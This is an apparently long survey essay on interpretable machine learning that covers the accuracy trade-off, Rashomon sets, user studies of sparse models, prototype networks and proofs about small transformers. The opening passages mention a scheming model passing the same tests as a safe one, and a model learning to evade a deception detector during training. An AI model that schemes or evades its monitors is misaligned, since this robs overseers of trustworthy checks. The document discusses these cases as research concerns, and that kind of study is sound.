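Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's autoencoder, defended the older programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He mainly argues that some hypotheses are hard to tell apart from the outside. For example, a model that behaves well because it is safe may pass the same tests as one that behaves well because it is scheming. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which can give a programmer a misleading picture that a proper debugger would correct at once.

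Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, while understanding why it works gives people a better chance of seeing what would break it. For example, the subtraction used on Sonnet 4.5 helped with that model, but it gives us no way to know whether a later model will represent tests in the same way.

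Nanda's team says that complete understanding is hard to pursue without a measure of progress. Gao replies that researchers can measure progress well by replacing a network's activations with what their explanations predict and seeing how much worse the network performs. He concedes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this sort, which he treats as room for improvement. The zero scores are also a fair measure of how far the programme is from its goal, and they support Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about short explanations of large models.

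A commenter on Gao's essay questioned whether the goal makes sense, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even a complete answer to one question would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which again requires knowing about the rest. This is harder in practice because when a researcher disables one part of a network, another part sometimes compensates. The commenter asked how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one if researchers settle for answers that are merely well supported.

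Another commenter suggested that the difference between a simple detector and deeper understanding will appear when developers act on what they find. If a company trains a model until a simple detector stops detecting deception, the model may have learned to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. Deeper understanding might let the company correct the cause and might be harder to evade, but nobody has yet shown this for a large model.

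Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible. He proposes starting with much smaller models, including ones trained from the start to have few connections, and hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He argues that studying it would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

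## Do interpretable models lose accuracy?

These positions differ on four factual questions: whether interpretable models lose accuracy, whether people understand them better, what a short explanation of a network leaves out, and whether anyone can build a language model sparse enough to read. The answer to the first determines how much Rudin's proposed rule against unnecessary black boxes would matter. It would affect most lenders and courts if equally accurate interpretable models nearly always exist, but would change little if they are rare.

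Simple models did well on COMPAS's task and on the New York power grid, but two cases are too few to tell how common this is. Rudin and her colleagues have therefore looked for a general reason to expect simple models to do well.

### Why many good models suggest a simple one

Breiman called the abundance of different but equally good models for the same data the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give entirely different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the effect into something people can measure. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the loss of model f on the training data. For yes/no predictions, the loss can simply be the share of cases the model gets wrong. If f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, the Rashomon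 set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where θ is the amount of extra loss one is willing to accept. If the best tree is wrong about 30% of people and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that is wrong about 31% or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of F that belongs to this set.

Suppose F contains a smaller class of simple models, as the class of linear formulas contains the scoring systems with a few whole-number points. If even one simple model performs nearly as well on new cases as the best model in F, an analyst can search the simple class alone and lose very little accuracy. The analyst doesn't know in advance whether such a model exists, but a large Rashomon ratio makes it more likely. Semenova and colleagues first assume that the simple models are a random sample of F. If F has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a sample of 526 is enough for their guarantee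 to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real interpretable models aren't a random sample. Their more realistic version of the argument assumes that every good model in F has a simple model close to it, and that models close to each other have similar losses. A large Rashomon set must then contain many simple models. The reasoning is valid, but the first assumption already implies that the best model has a simple model close to it, and by the second assumption that simple model has a similar loss.

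That assumption can hold without producing a readable model. Decision trees compute step functions, which can approximate many smoother functions to any accuracy with enough steps. But a standard bound on the error shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of steps and d is the number of input variables. With ten variables, halving the bound takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many steps. A tree that size may still be simple in a mathematical sense, but it would be too large for a person to follow.

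Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify, so they recommend running several standard methods as an indirect test. Rudin and colleagues suggest boosted decision trees, random forests, support vector machines, neural networks and logistic regression. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a slower search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

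They also compared model classes of increasing complexity on 52 public datasets. In every case, moving to a larger class reduced the error at first. After a certain point, the error stayed roughly level while the Rashomon ratio fell, so the extra complexity added many more bad models than good ones.

### How noise helps simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the large Rashomon sets of many datasets about people to noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes that the input variables can't account for. For example, whether someone commits a crime after leaving prison depends partly on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows when he is released.

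Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose the lender's rule from the sixteen-applicant example correctly identified everyone who would repay, while the shorter rule "high income and low debt" was wrong about three kinds of applicant in 16. Now suppose that luck reverses 30% of the outcomes at random. If a rule's error was e, it becomes

0.3 + (1 − 2 × 0.3) × e

The full rule is now wrong 30% of the time and the short rule 37.5%, so the gap between them has shrunk from about 19 percentage points to 7.5, even though the short rule hasn't improved. If luck reverses 40% of outcomes, the gap is less than four points.

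Semenova and colleagues describe a less direct route from noise to simpler models, which depends on what analysts do. Noise makes a model's mistakes more variable, so its performance on a limited training set becomes a less reliable guide to its performance on new cases. An analyst who checks models on held-out data will notice this and switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger fraction of the models in that class will perform nearly as well as the best one in it, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model would also do well.

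They tested parts of this process separately. On four datasets, the best depth for a CART tree fell as they added noise. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or linear models with more variables. When they reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees of depth four rose on average. The COMPAS data and a set of credit records from FICO, which were already noisy, had more good trees than cleaner datasets such as the Monk problems.

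One weakness of the ratio is that it compares each model with the best one in its own class. A class of very short trees could have a high ratio because they are all equally mediocre. Only the analyst's test on held-out data rules this out, and its result depends on how much data there is. In the bound that Semenova and colleagues use, the effect of noise shrinks with the square root of the number of records. For a bank with a hundred times as many records, the effect is therefore a tenth as large, and the bank may find that the complicated model does better.

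How noisy an outcome is also depends on the model's inputs. Breast cancer looks largely random given only a woman's age and family history, but much less so when her mammogram is included. A company that finds a simple model as accurate as a black box on its current data might therefore get a different result after collecting better data.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, and that it is unclear how far the link holds for performance measures other than counting right and wrong answers. They still conclude that it is false to assume black boxes are more accurate in noisy high-stakes fields. Their results are a good reason to look for a simple model first in these fields, but they don't guarantee that a simple model will match the best black box.

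### Gain, loss or no change

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) study what happens when an analyst may use only interpretable models. They don't define interpretability and assume only that someone has divided the available models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones. A trained model's error has two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the allowed class, and the estimation error is the extra error from having to choose a model with limited data.

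Restricting the class can't reduce the approximation error, since the best model may be among those excluded. But it often reduces the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit accidents in the training data. Suppose the best unrestricted model is wrong 20% of the time and the best interpretable one 22%. With 1,000 records, estimation error adds six points for the unrestricted class and two for the interpretable class. If it shrinks with the square root of the number of records, as standard bounds do, the total errors are:

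| Records | Unrestricted | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 + 6 = 26% | 22 + 2 = 24% |
| 4,000 | 20 + 3 = 23% | 22 + 1 = 23% |
| 16,000 | 20 + 1.5 = 21.5% | 22 + 0.5 = 22.5% |

As the dataset grows, the same restriction on the same problem first improves accuracy, then makes no difference, then lowers it by a point. This partly explains how Rudin and the designers of DARPA's chart could both appeal to experience. It also means that a finding of "no trade-off" on a small dataset may not hold for a company with far more data.

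In *Disciplining Deliberation*, the philosopher Fazelpour (2024) makes the same point in terms of sets. Interpretability reduces accuracy only if no interpretable model belongs to the set of accurate ones, so it would be a mistake to assume in advance either that it does or that it doesn't. Fazelpour adds that people's decisions depend on how they use a model as well as on its accuracy, so a less accurate model could still lead to more accurate decisions.

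In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) propose measuring how much accuracy simpler models lose on each dataset. They look for the model with the lowest error at each permitted level of complexity, then plot these errors to show the loss at each step towards simplicity.

In one small example, a formula predicts a child's age from height and body weight, both put on a standard scale. The best formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × body weight, with an average squared error of 0.25. It follows from the example's figures that the best formula using height alone has an error of about 0.42, and that ignoring both variables gives 2.04. Dropping body weight therefore raises the error by about 0.17, and dropping height as well raises it by another 1.62.

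Bertsimas and colleagues point out that counting variables ignores how accurate a model is at each step of reading it, and they propose measures that also take this into account. Heavier children are usually older, yet the formula subtracts body weight. A reader who starts with the weight term has a model with an error of 4.74, which is worse than having no model. Starting with the height term gives an error of 1.13. The proposal is sensible, but it means the reported loss of accuracy from requiring interpretability depends on the chosen measure. A company that wanted to keep its black box could pick a very strict measure and report a large loss.

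### Tables of data

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and several universities. Entrants received about 10,000 anonymised records of people who had applied for credit secured on their homes, each with 23 input variables, and had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The organisers expected entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it.

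Rudin's team at Duke University found that it didn't need a black box model for a FICO competition. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Radin report that deep neural networks and older statistical methods differed in accuracy by less than 1%, which was within the margin of error from random sampling. The team submitted an interpretable model that groups related variables, gives the applicant a risk score for each group, and combines the scores. It didn't win the main prize, but FICO gave it a special award.

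The contest is good evidence that any loss of accuracy on these data was small, but it can't rule one out. If a model predicts correctly for 74% of people, an estimate of its accuracy from a test on 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, but a real difference of half a percentage point could still go unnoticed. For a lender with a million applicants, that would mean 5,000 more wrong predictions.

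Older evidence is similar. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Hand had found more than 15 years earlier that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. The remaining gap can still be noticeable. For example, if always guessing the more common outcome is right 70% of the time and a complex model is right 90% of the time, a simple model with nine-tenths of the complex model's improvement over guessing is right 88% of the time.

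Simple models have also become more flexible. A generalised additive model computes

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

where each x is an input variable, each f is a curve that the computer fits to the data, and b is a constant. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. An additive model could follow the bend in COMPAS's treatment of age, for example, and a reader could see the bend by plotting the curve for age.

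Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned each method extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An earlier study by much of the same team, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reached the same conclusion with five additive models and six traditional ones. This conclusion means only that the more interpretable model isn't always less accurate. Black boxes could still be more accurate on some of the datasets.

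Additive models add up the effect of each variable separately, so they do badly when an outcome depends on a combination of several variables. The loan rule that approves applicants with an odd number of yeses is an extreme case. A model that adds a score for each answer and approves people above a cut-off can be right about at most 11 of the 16. Few real tables are like that. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose accuracy where such combinations dominate but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets. It also reports that boosted decision trees, which add together many small trees, generally beat deep neural networks on tables. Boosted trees are therefore the harder comparison for an interpretable model.

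Accuracy can also depend on which interpretable method is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods with one another on 216 real datasets. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines (additive models that build their curves from small trees) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) were consistently strong. For choosing between two classes, no method was consistently ahead, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which would do best, so an analyst may have to try several.

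Billa and colleagues also found that models took much longer to train with methods designed to make them sparse. They call this extra training time an "interpretability tax", and an organisation may face it even when the final model is just as accurate.

The black boxes have also improved. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, a lot of them artificial. Given a new table of examples, they predict the missing outcomes without further training. According to the blog post *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, the sensible advice in December 2025 would have been to use these models only for very small datasets, but they now stand alongside boosted trees and tuned neural networks.

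In its own tests, the industry research firm AIMultiple found that TabPFN-3.5 and a rival called LimiX-2 had an average AUC of 0.892 on tables with more than 10,000 rows and a mixture of data types, compared with 0.876 for the best boosted trees. The interpretable model in these tests was logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes/no outcomes. It averaged 0.912 on the smallest numeric tables, where LimiX-2 averaged 0.937, but only 0.775 on small mixed tables.

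These are one company's averages, and logistic regression is a weak representative of interpretable models because it can't fit curved relationships. But Kruschel and colleagues made their comparison before tabular foundation models became strong rivals, so their finding of "no strict trade-off" needs testing again. Many benchmarks help little here because they compare black boxes with one another. The benchmark in *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, for example, didn't even include logistic regression.

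The best scores may also come from combining models. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) found that performance depended heavily on how researchers validated their models and on whether they combined several versions of each one. An average of many versions is usually harder to read than any one of them, so a method that looks readable in a paper may be harder to read in its highest-scoring form.

### Mammograms

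The evidence that interpretable models lose accuracy is clearer for images. Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from her mammogram. Donnelly and colleagues, including Rudin, suspected that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. They built a simpler version, AsymMirai, and compared the two in a 2024 paper in *Radiology*.

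AsymMirai keeps the layers of Mirai that process each image but replaces the later ones with a calculation people can follow. It compares corresponding areas of the two breasts and bases the risk score on where they differ most. The study included 81,824 patients. For cancer within one year, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71.

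At one year, AsymMirai would therefore rank a woman who develops cancer as lower risk than one who doesn't in about 21 of 100 random pairs, compared with 16 for Mirai. Donnelly and colleagues reasonably took this as evidence that comparing the two breasts explains much of Mirai's accuracy. But a hospital that chose AsymMirai would give up some accuracy for a model that is only partly interpretable. A doctor can see which areas AsymMirai compared, but not what counts as a difference, because the layers taken from Mirai determine that.

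Such results show that we can't assume findings on tabular data also hold for images. They don't refute Rudin's general claim, since someone may yet build a better interpretable model for mammograms.

### Language, code and games

The noise argument helps even less when the input largely determines the right output. If the best model makes no mistakes and θ is 0.01, every model in the Rashomon set is wrong at most 1% of the time, so any two of them disagree on at most 2% of cases. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time, two models in the set could disagree on as many as 62% of cases. Semenova and colleagues proved a similar limit on the average disagreement, and that limit rises with the best model's error. With little noise, then, an interpretable model has to give the same answer as the best model nearly every time to be about as accurate.

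Many of the tasks people give large models have definite right answers. The sum of 36 and 59 is always 95, a program either sorts a list correctly or doesn't, and the rules of chess determine which moves preserve a win. Language is noisier because several words could often come next, but the context still determines many words, such as the name of a character introduced three pages earlier. A simple model might do well where several words are plausible and still fail to predict the ones that the context determines.

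In Semenova and colleagues' argument, analysts also turn to simpler models because complicated ones do worse on held-out data. But language model developers have generally found that larger networks predict unseen text better. They also have enormous amounts of data, so they benefit less from the lower estimation error of a simple model class. Dziugaite and colleagues add that if the unrestricted class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error may shrink much faster than usual, in inverse proportion to the amount of data rather than to the square root of that amount. Four times as much data would then cut the error to a quarter instead of a half.

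Simple models for such tasks may still exist. The odd-number rule contains no noise, yet it is only a few words long. A short program that tried every possible continuation would play perfect chess, though no computer could finish running it. But the noise argument gives no reason to expect a model that is both readable and usable, so researchers have to find out by trying to build one, as some are doing with sparse language models.

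### When a search fails

A poor result from CART is weak evidence that no accurate interpretable model exists. Even when CORELS finishes its search, its proof of optimality covers only rule lists built from the candidate conditions it was given.

Adding a single input variable can reduce the number of rules a model needs. The odd-number lender's eight rules become one if the analyst adds a column that records whether the number of yeses is odd. Rudin's team also relied on constructed variables for the power grid. Searching over the original columns would not reveal that such a variable was missing.

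A simple model may also exist but be too hard to find. The lender's original rule approves people with "high income and low debt, or a long history and no defaults". Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules with three such clauses instead of two. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no method can always find an accurate three-clause rule in a reasonable time as the number of variables grows, even when the data follow such a rule perfectly.

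It is much easier to find a longer version that makes the same decisions. For the two-clause rule, this version approves anyone who meets all four of these conditions:

- high income or a long history
- high income or no defaults
- low debt or a long history
- low debt or no defaults

A computer can start with every possible condition of this form and delete any that at least one approved applicant fails. With three clauses, each condition combines three answers, so thirty yes/no variables give 60³ = 216,000 combinations. These are easy to check, but the surviving list may be far too long for anyone to read. A lender could honestly report that it had found an accurate model but no interpretable one, even though a three-clause rule would have been just as accurate.

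This is a worst-case result, and programs such as CORELS often finish on problems of practical size. But a regulator applying Rudin's rule would need to know whether the company found an interpretable model, which kinds of model and which variables it tried, and whether its search finished or ran out of time.

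## Do people understand sparse models better?

A simple model that predicts as well as a black box is only useful to its readers if they can use it to do something. Researchers usually measure simplicity by counting rules or input variables, and Rudin defends small counts partly on the grounds that human memory is limited. Several groups have tested whether people understand smaller models better, and the results depend on the task.

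### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in the United States estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, including floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model was a linear formula that used only bathrooms and floor area for some people and all eight facts for others. Some people in each group could see the formula's weights, while the rest saw only its price. On ordinary apartments both formulas gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

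The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

People predicted the model's output best when they could see the two-variable formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Most people can roughly work that out in their heads. People who saw the eight-variable formula did worst, even worse than those who saw no weights.

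Being able to predict the model didn't make people follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, the estimates of people who saw the short formula differed from the model's prices about as much as the estimates of those who saw only the output of the long one, although the first group rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. On average, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price.

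The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The short formula prices it about $640,000 higher than a 788-square-foot apartment with one bathroom. People who could see a formula's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The other was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see the weights made worse estimates of its sale price than people who couldn't, and those who had worked without a model made the best estimates.

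A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results, so New York's unusual prices don't explain the findings.

### Why seeing the weights hid the mistake

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew that there would be a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could then measure how far each person moved towards the model's price:

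weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a model's price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway toward the model's price, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-variable formula as for the hidden eight-variable one. Describing the hidden model as a human expert instead of a model did not significantly change the weight either.

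This time, though, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. They had already looked at each apartment on its own, so they may have noticed the extra bathrooms before the weights could distract them.

The fourth experiment tested that idea on 800 people, who were all given the two-variable formula. Some received a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who received no warning, those who could see the formula's weights again stayed closer to its inflated prices than those who couldn't. People who received the warning corrected the prices more, and the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the details of the formula probably drew attention away from the apartment.

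The participants were members of the public doing a short paid task, and an estate agent might behave differently. The two-variable formula also ignored six facts that people could see on the screen, which may have made it look crude. But a model with two weights is about as sparse as a model can be, and showing people those weights still made them worse at catching a large mistake.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

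In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) timed people as they used different explanations. The explanations were sets of if-then rules about which food or medicine suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check one they were given, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

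Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took, and each newly defined concept, such as a name for a combination of conditions, added about six. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no reliable effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out the conditions, although the researchers had expected names to help.

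This is a problem for methods that count rules. CORELS adds the same penalty, λ, for every rule, but by these timings, introducing one new concept should add as much penalty as five or six extra rules. Readers already know what "an odd number" is, but they would have to learn a term that a bank invented for some combination of debts and income. Such a term would shorten the bank's model but might still make it slower to use, at least at first. Lage and colleagues' participants had little chance to get used to a new concept, since each question concerned a different alien. A doctor who uses a term every day may not be slowed down by it at all.

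No kind of complexity significantly affected how often people were right. This may be because the researchers asked people to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions, which left about 370 of the 900 recruits. The remaining participants probably coped with harder rules by taking longer.

People made more mistakes when asked whether a change would alter the answer than when asked to work out a recommendation, and they took 9 to 21 seconds longer. A refused loan applicant usually wants to know whether a change would alter the decision, so a model that is easy to apply may still be hard for her to use.

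### Teachers and property workers

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues asked 168 people in school education about models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail, and 168 people in the property industry about models that predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear formula) and one random forest, with or without a SHAP display. For each model, participants predicted one of its decisions and named its most important input variable.

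On average, people did about as well with the random forests as with the interpretable models on both tasks. They predicted decisions best with a random forest, without SHAP for the students and with SHAP for the houses. The decision tree was the worst model for naming the most important variable. Many people chose the variable in the tree's first question or at the end of a branch, even though they had a list that ranked a different variable highest.

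Everyone received such a ranking, including the people who used a random forest. The study therefore compared interpretable models with black boxes that came with a useful summary, not with unexplained black boxes. The naming task was also confusing, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge, because people saw a single student or house but had to answer a question about the model as a whole. With about 160 answers for each type of model in each field, the study could easily have missed a true difference of up to about 11 percentage points.

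According to the study's results section, people found the interpretable models significantly more confusing, but according to its discussion, there was no significant difference on any measure. About a third of the answers came from people who found a system confusing. School staff who found a system confusing were generally worse at predicting its decisions, except with the random forest without SHAP, which gave them the least to read.

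Bell and colleagues compare this to knowing what a television does without knowing how it produces a picture. The comparison fits their prediction task, but that kind of understanding doesn't help someone like Glenn Rodríguez, who already knew his COMPAS score and needed to check how the tool had produced it.

### What a short model is good for

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their misleading apartments by reading the model's formula. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they knew it would overprice a small apartment with several. Seeing that weight distracted people from the model's mistake on a single apartment, but it let the researchers predict a class of mistakes before anyone relied on the model. Like an auditor, the researchers were looking for faults and had time to think.

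So sparsity helps people work out a model's output, and it should help them redo a disputed calculation or look for bad rules in advance. These are the uses that matter most in Rudin's argument about courts. There is much less evidence that a judge who can read the formula will know when to overrule it. In the apartment experiments, readable weights didn't help people judge when to overrule the model, and in three of the four experiments they made people worse at this on the strangest cases.

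In a pilot study, people who had seen the two-variable formula apparently absorbed it, because their first estimates for new apartments began to fall close to the prices it would give. This is useful if field workers must apply a good rule from memory, but the drawback is that people can absorb a bad rule just as easily.

Shorter explanations don't always improve understanding. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. They also cite Bussone and colleagues, who found that very detailed explanations from a medical system made people trust it more but rely on it too much, while short ones made them trust it less and rely on it too little.

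Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people judge a case themselves before they see the model's output, and that software warn them about unusual cases and show the model's weights only on request. Their third and fourth experiments give some support to the first two suggestions. A hospital or court could also adopt those two with a black box, so neither is a reason to prefer an interpretable model.

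### Few variables, but obscure ones

A model with only a few input variables can still be meaningless to someone who doesn't know what those variables measure. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this when choosing a model's variables. They used the Feature Understandability Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate how well they understand an input variable, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome.

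The researchers collected ratings for two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about predicting whether someone smokes from medical measurements. For each model, they took the ten most predictive variables and kept the five that people rated easiest to understand. They compared the result with a model that used the five most predictive variables regardless of the ratings. The two versions were equally sparse but differed in how familiar their variables were.

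For smoking, the ordinary method chose gender, age, triglycerides and two liver-enzyme measurements, ALT and GTP. The new method kept gender and age, and replaced the rest with waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol. Familiarity cost little accuracy:

| Data and model | Most predictive five | Easier five |
|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, decision tree | 74.6% | 73.1% |
| Phone customers, random forest | 75.1% | 75.3% |
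| Smoking, decision tree | 76.1% | 75.6% |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.7% | 75.5% |

(The figures are balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two possible outcomes.)

The ratings also improved by only about a third of a point on a five-point scale. They came from 54 people who were not chosen for any connection with phone companies or medicine, and each variable received about 13 or 14 ratings. The participants rated their own understanding, which can differ from how well they would do on a test. Rossberg and colleagues haven't yet tested whether anyone finds the resulting explanations easier to use, so their study shows only that the method is feasible.

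People rated hearing in the left ear as the hardest variable in the medical data, even though it isn't a technical idea. The researchers suspect that people didn't know what the numbers recorded for it meant. If so, a sentence of documentation might have helped more than removing the variable.

The way a computer stores a variable can also make an explanation confusing. Software often splits a category such as "type of contract" into separate yes/no columns. As a result, one of the explanations for a customer with a two-year contract lists "two year" as a reason to expect him to stay and "not month-to-month" as a reason to expect him to leave. Each word is familiar, but the two statements describe the same contract and seem to contradict each other.

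### Networks that compare a picture with stored examples

Photographs have no named variables to choose from. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), including Rudin, proposed ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. It is the best-known example of the interpretable networks Rudin accepts for images.

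ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary image network, which turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of at least 128 numbers describing roughly one patch of the picture. The next layer stores prototypes, which are lists of the same length. In the bird experiments there were ten for each of 200 species, or 2,000 in all. For every prototype, this layer measures the distance d to each cell and converts it into a similarity score:

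similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With a natural logarithm, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores as its measure of how strongly the prototype appears anywhere in the picture.

The last layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to give each species a total. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 for similarity to a stored woodpecker's head and 4.4 for a stored wing. If both weights were 1, these would add 10.9 points to that species' total. Training pushes the weights between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero, so a reader needs only about ten comparisons to follow one species' score.

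During training, Chen and colleagues also replace each prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so the researchers can always show what a prototype looks like. An explanation might be that the bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those in training photographs of clay-colored sparrows. These comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the answer, unlike a saliency map added afterwards.

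Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the original. The differences in accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.9 percentage points to a loss of 3.5, and four of the six versions did worse. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of the best networks of the time. The combined model works the same way, but a reader has three times as many comparisons to check.

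### What the network counts as similar

The explanation "this head looks like that head" may lead people to assume that the network judges likeness roughly as they do. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption. They point out that ProtoPNet measures distances between lists of numbers produced by an ordinary image network, and that two patches can be close by that measure without looking alike to a person.

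In their first experiment, they started with photographs of birds that ProtoPNet identified correctly, matching a head prototype to the bird's head. They then changed each picture too slightly for a person to see, altering no pixel by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. The network still named the right species, but the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, with a very high similarity score.

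That noise had to be designed, so it mainly shows what an attacker could do. The second experiment is closer to something that could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, as if the photographs had come from different sources. They then showed the trained network compressed and uncompressed copies of the same test picture. The copies looked almost the same to a person, but the similarity scores fell sharply without the compression, and accuracy fell too.

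The network had apparently learned to recognise those species by traces of compression, much as Zech and colleagues' network could use signs of which hospital an X-ray came from. Yet its explanation still pointed to a part of the bird. The explanation accurately showed which patches the network had compared and how many points each comparison added, but it left out what made the patches similar, which was what a person most needed to know.

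Hoffmann and colleagues don't think this makes prototypes useless. With birds, anyone can see that a head has been matched to a stomach. They worry more about medical images, where a doctor may be unable to tell a meaningful resemblance from an accidental one. The same concern arises for Barnett and colleagues' mammogram network.

*Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) describes later versions of the design, with prototypes that are larger or vary in size and position, and proposes another meant to keep the underlying network's full accuracy. A better-shaped patch may be easier to recognise, but the network could still match it for reasons that nobody can see. Hoffmann and colleagues tried to address this more directly by training ProtoPNet on altered pictures. This made its comparisons more stable but reduced its accuracy, so the small loss that Chen and colleagues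 measured may understate how much accuracy is lost when explanations are made reliable.

Another response is to explain the prototypes themselves. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) does this by applying a separate method to ProtoPNet after training. A doctor could learn more from this than from a pair of matching patches, but it is a post-hoc explanation, so someone would have to check whether it describes the network accurately.

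## What is lost when an explanation of a network is made short or readable

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to predict how well it will do without running it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how some small networks operate and used that knowledge to prove that each network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Relying on more of the explanation makes the proof shorter but lowers the accuracy it can guarantee, and the size of that drop measures how much is lost by simplifying.

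### Proving that a network can find the largest number

In the Max-of-K task, a network receives K whole numbers and must output the largest. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which allows 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) different inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers on this task, each with one attention component and no MLPs. They could test every input, so they knew the networks' exact average accuracy, 99.92%.

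The weights showed how the networks did it. The attention a number receives grows about 3.4-fold for each step up in size, and the network then copies whatever it attends to. The 40 gets about 53% of the attention when the input is 39, 39, 40, 39, and practically all of it when the input is 5, 10, 40, 20.

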